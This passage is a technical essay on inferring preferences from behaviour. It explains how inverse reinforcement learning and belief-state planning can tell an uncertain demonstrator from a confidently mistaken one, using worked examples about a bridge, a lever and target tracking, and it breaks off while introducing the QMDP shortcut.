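# Telling an uncertain demonstrator from a confidently mistaken one when inferring preferences

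## What it means for a demonstrator to be unsure, and to be wrong

Preference inference is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists have done this since the 1970s by fitting choice models to data on people's decisions. Machine learning researchers took up the same problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Rawat and Rust survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery.

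Suppose a driver leaves a fast road for a slow one. The driver may like the scenery, may have heard that there might have been an accident ahead and want to be safe, or may be certain, wrongly, that the fast road is closed. The recorded trip is the same in all three cases, but the driver likes the slow road only in the first. We therefore have to assume something about what the driver believed to infer preferences from the trip.

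The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose choices are on record. The observer is the person or program trying to infer what the demonstrator values.

### From actions to rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. The reward R(s, a) is a number for how much the demonstrator values taking action a in state s. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) are the rules that give the probability of each next state s′ after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

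Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over next states, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on well from s′.

Real demonstrators don't always take the best action, so most observers assume softmax choice, in which better options are more likely and nothing is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random. When β is large, they pick the best action almost every time. Rawat and Rust point out that inverse reinforcement learning and economics interpret this formula differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator prefers to mix actions. In economics, the demonstrator always does what is best, and the apparent randomness comes from parts of the reward that the observer can't see. Under the economic interpretation, anything the observer leaves out of the model,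 including the demonstrator's beliefs, will look like noise.

The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards from actions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior probability for each possible reward function and multiply it by the softmax probability of the observed actions under that function. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that someone values apples at 2 and pears at 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, a person who prefers apples picks the apple with probability 0.73, and a person who prefers pears picks it with probability 0.27. After seeing the person pick one apple, the observer therefore assigns probability 0.73 to their preferring apples. After three apples in a row, that probability rises to 0.95.

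This procedure makes two assumptions about the demonstrator's beliefs. The first, which Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly, is that the demonstrator follows a fixed rule from states to actions, so earlier observations don't affect what they do now. A demonstrator who learns as they go violates this assumption. The second is that the demonstrator's beliefs about how the world moves are correct, which the observer assumes by computing Q from the true dynamics. Economists call this rational expectations, and a demonstrator with false beliefs about the world violates it. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption, but it is made because choices alone, without further restrictions, do not determine reward, beliefs and discount factor together.

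### Planning with a belief

An MDP allows the next state to be random but assumes the demonstrator knows the current one. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard model without that assumption, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) of making observation o after action a has led to state s′. The demonstrator receives the observations but never sees the state itself.

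What should such a demonstrator carry around in their head? One candidate is a best guess at the state. Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot in an office building that is almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. It could simply act as if it were on the likelier floor, and sometimes that would do. But a lost robot may be better off reading a sign, and it can only work that out if it keeps track of how lost it is. So they use a belief state: a probability distribution b over everything the state might be. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

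b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The belief update applies the dynamics to the old belief, weights each resulting state by how well it accounts for the observation, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

Their worked example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three squares look alike. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and moves east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. An agent that can't move any further at either end of the row stays put. After the move, but before it looks around, its belief is 0.07 on the first square, 0.30 on the second, 0.33 on the goal and 0.30 on the fourth. It then doesn't see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. A second move east, again with no goal in sight, gives 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so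 the agent has learned a good deal about where it is from not seeing the goal.

Planning works as before, with beliefs in place of states:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

The first sum is the expected reward under the current belief, and the second is over the observations that might follow. The softmax choice rule stays the same, except that Q(b, a) replaces Q(s, a).

Because the future value depends on the updated belief b′, an action can be worth taking purely for what it reveals. Such an action is information-seeking, and the value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before choosing. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) measures this gain relative to a planner who acts as if no later observation could change their mind. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with two doors, one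 hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. After two growls from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97 and the expected reward is about 6.7. The best long-run plan is to listen until one side is two growls ahead.

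A belief-state planner is a demonstrator who knows they are unsure, updates on evidence and accounts for their uncertainty when planning. They may gather information, and they may also hedge by choosing an option that is acceptable in several possible worlds but best in none.

Kaelbling and colleagues notice that the expected reward in this model seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the reward it expects is, on average, the reward it gets. This reply holds as long as the agent's model is correct.

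### Planning well for the wrong world

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a demonstrator who chooses near-optimally according to an internal set of dynamics, which may differ from the real ones. The formal change is tiny. The demonstrator's own transition function T replaces the true T inside the Q-function, while the world still follows the true T. The resulting behavior can look terrible. Reddy and colleagues mention tennis players who hit the ball into the net and drivers who skid on icy roads, and they cite classic experiments in which people ignored or underestimated inertia when judging how thrown objects move. On this account, nothing is wrong with the tennis player's goals or planning, but the player is mistaken about how the ball flies.

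A confidently mistaken demonstrator plans well given their beliefs, but is certain of something false about the dynamics or the state of the world. An example is someone who walks briskly to a shop they are certain is open and finds it shut.

A demonstrator can be sure of the dynamics without being sure what will happen. A gambler can be certain that a die is fair and still not know how it will land. If the die is loaded, the gambler is confidently mistaken, even though all their predictions are probabilities.

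Reddy and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator's internal dynamics stay fixed. They defend this for someone who has practised with a remote-controlled machine and still finds it unintuitive, which seems fair. The assumption is harder to accept over months or years, because a player who keeps hitting the ball into the net has repeated evidence of the mistake.

### Three questions about a belief

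Being unsure and being wrong are both ways of not knowing the truth. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) lists "False beliefs and uncertainty" as a single kind of departure from optimal choice. This does no harm mathematically, because one probability distribution can represent either. In one of the paper's examples, a hungry walker heads past a noodle shop that is closed, and the observer has to guess how likely the walker thought it was to be open. The walker is unsure at a probability of 0.5, sure and wrong at 1, and a bit of both at 0.9. In that last case, the single category doesn't help determine which matters.

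It is better to ask separately whether the demonstrator's belief is about the present state or the dynamics, whether the demonstrator is certain of it, and whether it is true, since the answers can come in any combination.

| Belief about | Strength | If accurate | If inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | Certain | Sure the shop is open, and it is | Sure the shop is open, and it has closed |
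| Present state | Unsure | Gives 0.7 to "open" on the sort of evening when it opens seven times in ten | Gives 0.7 on the sort of evening when it opens twice in ten |
| Dynamics | Certain | Sure the canal path leads to the shop, and it does | Sure the canal path leads to the shop, and it ends at a fence |
| Dynamics | Unsure | Gives 0.5 to a path on a map that is right half the time | Gives 0.95 to a path on the same map |

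A belief held with probability 0.7 is hard to call true or false, so the natural standard for it is the probability a correct model would give based on the demonstrator's actual evidence. People can miss that standard without being certain of anything. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone looking for a lost phone whose memory of the last few hours has decayed. The searcher applies Bayes' rule correctly, and with the right dynamics, to a corrupted record of what they saw and did. The resulting belief may be spread over several rooms and still favor the wrong ones. Each step of the search is sensible given that belief, but looks irrational to an observer who knows what the evidence supported.

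Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a demonstrator who is certain and right. The textbook belief-state planner is unsure but assigns accurate probabilities, and the confidently mistaken demonstrator is certain and wrong. Zhu's forgetful searcher is a fourth case, who is unsure and assigns inaccurate probabilities, and many real people probably do the same.

### Certainty as a limit, and dynamics as a hidden state

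A probability distribution over possible states can describe both an uncertain demonstrator's beliefs and a confidently mistaken one's. The confidently mistaken demonstrator assigns all of the probability to a single wrong state. As long as the true state doesn't change, Bayes' rule will never move that probability elsewhere, because the update multiplies each state's old probability by some factor, and every other state starts at zero.

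Near-certainty differs from certainty because evidence can still change it. Suppose the walker believes with probability 0.99 that the noodle shop is open, then sees dark windows, which are ten times as likely if the shop is closed as if it is open. That probability falls to 0.91. A second, independent clue of the same strength lowers it to just under 0.50. A walker who started at exactly 1 would still be at 1 after both clues.

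If the walker tries the door and finds it locked, which they had thought impossible for an open shop, their surprise is infinite, because surprise is defined as minus the logarithm of the probability the demonstrator had given to what happened. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) handles this by giving the agent fallback beliefs for events to which it had assigned zero probability. The paper illustrates this with the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The growing number of snakes was inconsistent with the governor's original theory, so he had to abandon it. The paper contrasts him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day to make the sun rise. The tribe is just as wrong, but because it never skips a day, it never sees anything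 that its theory fails to predict.

Halpern and colleagues allow, as a special case, an agent who is always certain of exactly one causal model and replaces it when the evidence forces a change. They cite psychological work by Bramley and colleagues (2017) suggesting that people actually do this. If so, an observer who models a confident person needs a separate rule for what that person comes to believe after being contradicted, because Bayes' rule doesn't provide one.

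The line between state and dynamics is also thinner than it seems. Imagine that the dynamics depend on an unknown quantity θ, such as how slippery a road is. Treat θ as one more part of the state, a part that the demonstrator can't see and that never changes. Guez, Silver and Dayan, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), use this kind of move to turn doubt about the dynamics into doubt about the current state of a larger problem. The demonstrator predicts the next state by averaging over the candidate rules, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

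P(s′ | s, b, a) = ∫ b(θ) T(s′ | s, a; θ) dθ

They then update b(θ) when they see what happened. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a further extension that covers a demonstrator who is unsure of both the ordinary state and the dynamics.

The same mathematics therefore handles both kinds of belief, but the distinction still matters in practice. A mistake about whether the shop is open tonight can spoil one evening, while a mistake about how roads behave in frost affects every winter journey.

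A demonstrator can also be unsure about one thing and confidently mistaken about another, so calling one "uncertain" or "mistaken" requires saying about what. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulate an animal that forages at two boxes, each with a colored light that gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The animal handles its uncertainty about the food as a belief-state planner should, but it is sure of the wrong rates. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when the box is empty, and disappears with probability 0.05 when it is there; the animal plans as if these numbers were 0.20 and 0.10. It therefore expects the box to refill in 5 steps on average after being emptied, when the true figure is nearly 7. It also thinks that the box, if left alone, has food two thirds of the time, when the true share is three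 quarters.

### The traveller, the bridge and the road

For example, suppose a traveller has two routes to a town, a bridge and a road. Taking the bridge is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while taking the road is worth 6 either way. The traveller can't see the bridge from where the routes part, and believes it is open with probability p. Before setting off, they can phone to find out whether it is open, which reduces the payoff by 1, and then pick a route.

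This problem is a POMDP with two hidden states, open and closed. The belief state is a single number p, the traveller's probability that the bridge is open, and taking the bridge without checking has an expected reward of 10p. A belief-state planner is a traveller with p strictly between 0 and 1, for whom the value of checking the phone depends on p. A confidently mistaken traveller has p = 1 when the bridge is closed, or p = 0 when it is open.

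The false certainty may come from a mistake about the dynamics. A traveller convinced that high water never closes the bridge will set p = 1 during a heavy flood, and again during the next one.

The observer sees whether the traveller calls first and which route they take. The observer isn't told p or the road's value to this traveller, which is 6, and has to estimate both from the same one or two actions.

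## Theory: when the two kinds of demonstrator behave alike

Suppose the traveller's phone is dead, so their only action is a single choice between the bridge and the road. If they think there is a 0.5 probability that the bridge is open, they expect 5 from it and take the road for 6. Now suppose a second traveller is sure that a keeper tosses a fair coin every morning to decide whether to open the bridge. In fact there is no keeper, and the bridge closed for good last spring. The second traveller is confidently mistaken, but also expects 5 from the bridge and takes the road.

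### Only the average matters in a single decision

The match doesn't depend on the numbers. As before, an unsure demonstrator with belief b(θ) predicts by averaging over the candidate dynamics. Let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on where the action leads. The expected reward of one action is

Σ b(θ) Σ T(s′ | s, a; θ) R(s, a, s′) = Σ T̄(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

where the outer sum on the left runs over θ, the other sums run over next states, and T̄(s′ | s, a) is that average. The two sides differ only in the order of adding. On the right, the demonstrator's doubt has vanished into T̄, so someone who is certain of T̄ gets the same expected reward for every action, whatever the rewards are. Softmax choice depends only on those expected rewards, so the choice probabilities match too. An observer could watch a thousand such choices and learn nothing about which kind of demonstrator made them, as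 long as the demonstrators never find out what happened in between.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to judge machine predictions, and also covers predictions that are close to the best available ones but don't match them. Let d be the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a decision maker's predictions and the best available ones. If rewards run from 0 to 1, choosing by the worse predictions loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, so a divergence of 0.005 lowers expected reward by at most 0.1. This limits only the loss, and a tiny difference in prediction can still flip the choice between two nearly tied options.

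It's easy to average the wrong thing here. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through about the simplest case where this matters. Picture a cart at distance x from a mark. A push u moves it by b times u, and the demonstrator isn't sure of the gain b, which has mean μ and variance σ² in their belief. They want to minimise the squared distance left over plus U times the squared push, where U measures how much they dislike effort. If they treat their mean guess as the truth, they push by −μx/(U + μ²). But the push that minimises the expected cost is

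u = −μx / (U + σ² + μ²)

With μ = 1, σ² = 1 and U = 0, the unsure demonstrator pushes the cart half of the way, while someone sure that the gain is 1 pushes it all the way. A bigger push spreads out the cart's possible final positions, and the expected squared penalty grows with that spread. So the certain demonstrator who matches the unsure one is sure of the averaged *outcomes*, which means they think the gain varies at random from push to push, with mean 1 and variance 1.

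Other matches are more of a problem for the observer. Someone sure that the gain is 2 also pushes by half the distance from every starting point. So does someone who knows that the gain is 1 but dislikes effort, with U = 1. Because σ² and U appear in the formula only as a sum, an observer can't use single pushes to distinguish doubt from dislike of effort.

The average also has to cover everything that the reward depends on. Wen and colleagues imagine recommending two films out of four to a customer who is equally likely to be either of two types. One type is almost sure to enjoy film 1 and hate film 2, and the other is almost sure to do the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each please one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5. The average probabilities of enjoyment for the four films are 0.5, 0.5, 0.62 and 0.62, so a recommender who looks only at those numbers picks films 3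 and 4, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that the customer likes neither. A recommender who takes the two types into account picks films 1 and 2, and the customer will almost certainly enjoy one of them. The equivalence still holds for this single decision, but only between people who agree about *pairs* of films.

### Ten pulls of a lever

The same difference appears when a demonstrator makes several choices in a row. For example, suppose a lever pays 1 whenever it works and costs c to pull. Ana thinks the lever is equally likely to work every time or never. Ben is sure that it works half the time, at random. With one pull left, both expect 0.5 − c, and both pull if c is below 0.5.

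With ten pulls left, Ana's best plan is to try once and let the result decide. If the lever works, she makes 1 − c on all ten pulls. If it doesn't, she loses c and stops. Her expected gain is

½ × 10(1 − c) − ½ × c = 5 − 5.5c

which is positive for any cost below 10/11, or about 0.91. With n pulls left, her limit is n/(n + 1), so it is 0.67 with two pulls and 0.99 with a hundred. Ben's limit stays at 0.5 however many pulls remain, because he doesn't think a pull can teach him anything. Below that limit he never stops. Nine failures in a row look to him like bad luck.

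If both of them always take the action they think best, ten available pulls go like this:

| Cost per pull | What the lever really does | Ana pulls | Ben pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always works | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | Never works | Once | 10 times |
| 0.7 | Always works | 10 times | Never |
| 0.7 | Never works | Once | Never |

In the top row, where the lever works and is easy to pull, Ana's and Ben's records are identical to the end, so we can't tell from them that Ana has learned something Ben hasn't.

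Before anyone pulls the lever, Ana and Ben agree on every marginal prediction, meaning a prediction about a single outcome. Both give probability 0.5 to a success on the first pull, and also to a success on the tenth. They disagree about the joint prediction, which covers several outcomes together. Ana gives probability 0.5 to ten failures in a row, and Ben gives it 1 in 1,024. After a single pull, Ana's average probability of success moves to 0 or 1, while Ben's stays at 0.5. The averaging argument still applies to each of Ana's predictions, but she no longer acts as if she were certain of one fixed set of dynamics.

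Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should flip the mystery coin first, then stay with it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. They couldn't work this out from marginal predictions alone, which are 50:50 for both coins. Wen and colleagues extend the example to many fair options and one mystery option, and find that a program guided only by marginal predictions needs a number of tries roughly proportional to the number of options to find the best policy.

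Decision makers that look interchangeable one prediction at a time can behave quite differently over a run, and not only with coins. Osband and colleagues trained seven designs of neural network on randomly generated classification problems. Average errors on single (marginal) predictions were almost the same across the seven, from 0.122 to 0.130, but errors on ten predictions at once (joint predictions) ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. When the networks then made repeated choices and learned between them, their success correlated with the quality of their joint predictions but had no significant correlation with the quality of their marginal ones.

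### When acting teaches nothing

The two kinds of demonstrator may behave alike even over a long run of choices. In one well-known class of problems, the demonstrator remains uncertain no matter how many choices it makes, yet never has a reason to act just to gain information.

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. The demonstrator's observations of the state also contain Gaussian noise, and the demonstrator incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen, 2022) uses this setup to model people following a moving target with a computer mouse. The central result for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case is the separation principle, which lets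 us work out the best way to estimate the state separately from the best way to act on the estimate. The best estimator is the Kalman filter, which predicts the state, then moves that prediction toward each new observation by a fraction called the gain. The best controller treats the resulting estimate as if it were the true state.

Suppose the demonstrator's belief about the state has mean m and variance P, and an action u shifts the state by u. The expected squared error is then (m + u)² + P, and the action changes only the first term. Actions don't affect future values of P either, since those depend on the noise and the rules of motion. Uncertainty therefore adds the same amount to the expected error of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. It did affect the choice with the cart, because a bigger push made the outcome more uncertain.

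Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, study agents whose objective includes an explicit bonus for gaining information. They prove that in a linear-Gaussian world the bonus is the same for every plan, so even these agents don't explore. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example. An agent can stay at 0 or move to 2, and its next observation has noise variance 1 in either place. Each action then brings 0.55 nats of information (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms). If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², where x is the agent's position, staying still brings 0.55 nats and moving brings 0.17, so the choice of action now affects how much the agent learns.

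Doubt about the effect of one's own actions usually changes this. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) models each observation as an unknown gain times the input, plus noise of variance 1. An input u reduces the variance of the belief about the gain from P to P/(1 + Pu²). If P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

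A demonstrator who passes up a chance to learn by acting may still be uncertain, because learning is only worthwhile if the extra knowledge would lower later costs. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in the 1970s that, for a broad class of problems, acting on the mean estimate is optimal if and only if actions have no effect on later uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. For their own model, Wang and colleagues describe a whole family of future costs for which the mean-based action is still best at a given step, even though the demonstrator would learn more from other actions.

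Klenske and Hennig point out that nobody has a reason to probe on the last step, so probing needs a horizon of at least two steps. They also describe how, when a planner who looks only one step ahead is very unsure of the gain, σ² dominates the formula for the cart, so the push shrinks toward zero and the planner learns almost nothing. To an observer, this planner looks just like someone who is certain that pushing is useless.

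### Two trackers with the same gain

False beliefs can hide inside the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case as well. Ask Ana and Ben to follow a dot that drifts at random, with step variance q, while they see it with sensory noise of variance r. Assume for simplicity that the cursor goes exactly where they think the dot is. After a while, the variance P of their prediction just before each look settles at the positive solution of

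P² − qP − qr = 0

and the Kalman gain is P/(P + r).

The dot's true step variance, q, is 1. Ana has poor eyesight, with r = 2, and she knows both numbers. Her P is 2 and her gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Ben has sharper eyes, with r = 1, but he wrongly believes that q is 0.5. His P is 1 and his gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. At every step, each moves the cursor halfway to where they now see the dot. The gain depends only on the ratio of q to r, so Ben's mistake about the dot exactly offsets his better eyesight.

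If we play Ana and Ben the same dot movements many times, their average responses are the same at every moment and only the variability differs. At this gain, sensory noise adds a variance of r/3 to the cursor's position, which is 0.67 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben. An observer who fits only the average path has no evidence about which of them is mistaken. Lower error doesn't show that a demonstrator's beliefs are correct either, since Ben's mean squared error is 0.67 and Ana's is 1. With correct beliefs, Ben would use a gain of 0.62 and reduce his error to 0.62, so his mistake increases his error only slightly.

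Even the variability is weak evidence, because a shaky hand could account for the missing 0.33. The observer would then have to look at timing. On average, half of a deviation caused by sensory noise remains at the next step, while a tremor that is independent at each step has no lasting effect. For this kind of reason, Straub and colleagues estimate sensory noise, movement variability, effort cost and beliefs about the target together when they fit real tracking data. Some false beliefs are much easier to detect. In their model, a person who wrongly thinks that the target has a drifting velocity can overshoot it after a sudden jump and have to come back, which neither Ana nor Ben would do on average.

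### More unknowns than choices

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the reward, but usually they don't. In the example of the traveller with the dead phone, let w be the value of the road to them. With softmax choice and β = 1, the log-odds of taking the bridge are 10p − w. A traveller who is unsure whether the bridge is open (p = 0.5, w = 6) takes it 27% of the time. So does one who is sure that it's open but values the road highly (p = 1, w = 11), and one who is sure that it's closed but values the road little (p = 0, w = 1).

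Rawat and Rust show how bad this gets in general by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, the observer can learn |S|(|A| − 1) choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The unknowns are the discount factor, |S|(|A| − 1) rewards if we already know the reward of one action in each state, and the believed dynamics. Rawat and Rust count |S|²|A| numbers for the dynamics, which is slightly too many, because those probabilities also sum to one. The right figure is |S|(|S| − 1)|A|. With four states and two actions, that makes 4 observed numbers against 1 + 4 + 24 = 29 unknowns. (Their text calls this "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

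A count like this only suggests trouble. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove it for demonstrators who choose by softmax and take their own randomness into account when planning. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Then the reward

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed choices. So even an observer who knows the dynamics and the discount factor is left with one free number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left at that point.

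Cao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics, but their formula works just as well if false dynamics replace T. If v is zero everywhere, the dynamics drop out of the formula and the reward is (1/β) log P(a | s), which depends on the state and the act but not on the act's consequences. Rawat and Rust mention this reward as a trivial estimate that always fits perfectly. It fits whatever the demonstrator believes about the dynamics, so if the observer allows every possible reward, a fixed pattern of choices can't rule out any such belief.

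Choices alone are not enough to identify a demonstrator's beliefs and rewards, so the analyst has to add assumptions or other data. Economists often assume rational expectations and also fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for example by setting the reward for abandoning a serial novel to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the choices perfectly but gets the rewards wrong.

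Knowing the rewards helps more directly. If the observer knows that w = 6, a bridge share of 27% gives p = 0.5. In the problem with four states, even an observer who knows the rewards and the discount factor must infer 24 numbers for the beliefs from 4 choice probabilities, and so has to restrict the beliefs as well. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis servers that sets the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and assumes a limited form for the beliefs. But the averaging result still holds when the rewards are known, because a traveller with p = 0.5 may be either unsure about the bridge or sure about the keeper and the coin.

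A second environment can also help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) made an early case for watching a demonstrator in several environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if the reward is the same in both and the dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. Each environment alone leaves one free number per state, but both have to give the same reward for every state and action. With four states and three actions, this gives 12 equations for 8 unknowns. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward. Some rewards still can't be recovered. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a negative result for features of the world that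 actions don't influence, such as the weather. A traveller may love sunshine, but if both routes get the same weather, that preference won't affect which one they take.

The theorem about two environments again assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct in both. If they aren't, the observer may find that no single reward explains both sets of choices, which shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. A mistake that carries over from one environment to the other is worse, because it can go undetected. Suppose that the bridge is open half the time in one season and nine days in ten in another, and that a pessimistic traveller believes the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. With w = 6, the traveller's log-odds for the bridge are −3 and 1. An observer who assumes correct beliefs solves 5 − w = −3 and 9 − w = 1, and gets the same wrong answer, w = 8, in both seasons. To find the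 error, the observer would need an environment where they know what the traveller believes, such as one with a ferry to the same town that everyone knows always sails. The log-odds of choosing the ferry over the road are 10 − w, so the traveller's choices there give w = 6, and the observer can then recover the beliefs 0.3 and 0.7 from the bridge choices.

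## Theory: which actions set the two apart

To tell the two kinds of demonstrator apart, the observer needs an action that one would take and the other wouldn't. Suppose the traveller's phone works again, and a call to check the bridge still costs 1. The observer knows that the road is worth 6 to the traveller and wants to work out p, the traveller's probability that the bridge is open.

### Paying to find out

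Without the call, the traveller expects either 10p or 6, whichever is larger. If the call were free, they would expect 10p + 6(1 − p), because they would take the bridge when it's open and the road when it's closed. The value of information is the difference:

4p, for p up to 0.6

6(1 − p), for p above 0.6

The expected value of the call, before its cost, peaks at 2.4 when p = 0.6, where the traveller is indifferent between the two routes. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, because a traveller who is already certain doesn't expect to hear anything that would change their route. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove in general that this value can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. At a cost of 1, the call is worth making only if p is between 0.25 and 0.83.

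We now assume that the traveller chooses between the bridge, the road and the call by softmax, and always takes the better route after a call.

| p | Value of the call | Chance of calling at β = 1 | Chance of calling at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

A call is about 2.5 times as likely from a traveller with p = 0.6 as from one with p = 1 when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3. An observer who initially considered the two equally probable would, after seeing the call, assign the unsure traveller a probability of 0.72 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. So the same call can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how reliably the observer thinks this person chooses.

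Not calling is weaker evidence than calling. It counts against p = 0.6, but many unsure travellers have no reason to call either. At β = 3, a traveller with p = 0.9 skips the call 77% of the time, and one with p = 1 skips it 95% of the time. Even five mornings without a call favor certainty over p = 0.9 by a factor of only 3, if the traveller starts each morning with the same belief. Someone who is certain and right doesn't call either, so the observer also has to know whether the bridge was open.

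These figures use the same β for everyone, which may be a mistake. Wolff and Folli (2024) found in experiments that people with more uncertain beliefs more often made choices inconsistent with their stated beliefs. If the unsure traveller has β = 1 and the certain one has β = 3, calling favors doubt by a factor of 14, and not calling favors certainty by a factor of about 3.

The observer also needs to know how much utility the demonstrator loses by making the call. If the loss is 0.1, everyone with p between 0.025 and 0.983 should call. If it is 2, only those between 0.5 and 0.67 should, and above 2.4 nobody should. Someone who hates making phone calls can therefore look certain about bridges when they are actually unsure. Turning down information is much better evidence of certainty when the loss is close to zero than when it is large, so an experimenter who can control the loss should keep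 it small.

Reliability matters in the same way. Suppose the person who answers the phone is right only 80% of the time. At p = 0.6, the call is then worth 1.44 instead of 2.4. If it costs 1, it is worth making only when p is between 0.5 and 0.68. A traveller who thinks the person on the phone is guessing won't call at all.

### Curiosity, and yesterday's log

Some people like knowing things whether or not the knowledge is useful. Wei warns that a bonus for gaining information can distract an agent from its task. A traveller with p = 0.95 gets only 0.3 of practical value from the call, but also 0.20 nats of information. If they value a nat at 4, they will call, and an observer who ignores curiosity will conclude that p is below 0.83.

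Curiosity of this kind makes a doubtful traveller look more doubtful than they are, but it won't lead a traveller with p = 1 to call, since that traveller expects to learn nothing. One way to detect it is to make the road worth 12. No news about the bridge could then change anyone's route, so the call has no practical value, and people who keep calling must have some other reason.

A more serious problem comes from the traveller who is sure about the keeper and the daily coin. If the keeper has already tossed today's coin, this traveller wants to know how it landed. If they believe the coin gives "open" with probability 0.6, the call is worth 2.4 to them, the same as it is to someone who is unsure whether the bridge has closed for good. A call reveals doubt about today's *state*, which a person can have while being certain of false dynamics.

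To separate these two travellers by whether they doubt the rules, the observer has to offer evidence about the rules instead. Suppose they can buy a log that records whether the bridge was open yesterday. It's worth 2.4 to the traveller who thinks the bridge is either permanently open or permanently closed, because they can learn from it which is true. It's worth nothing to the traveller who is sure that a coin toss decides each day, because they think yesterday's toss has nothing to do with today's. The same difference explains why only one of the two lever-pullers experimented.

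### Unsure, but never asking

Some planners are unsure and still never pay for information. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP, which makes large POMDPs much easier to handle. It works out the value of each action in each state as if the state were visible, then averages those values using the belief:

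Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

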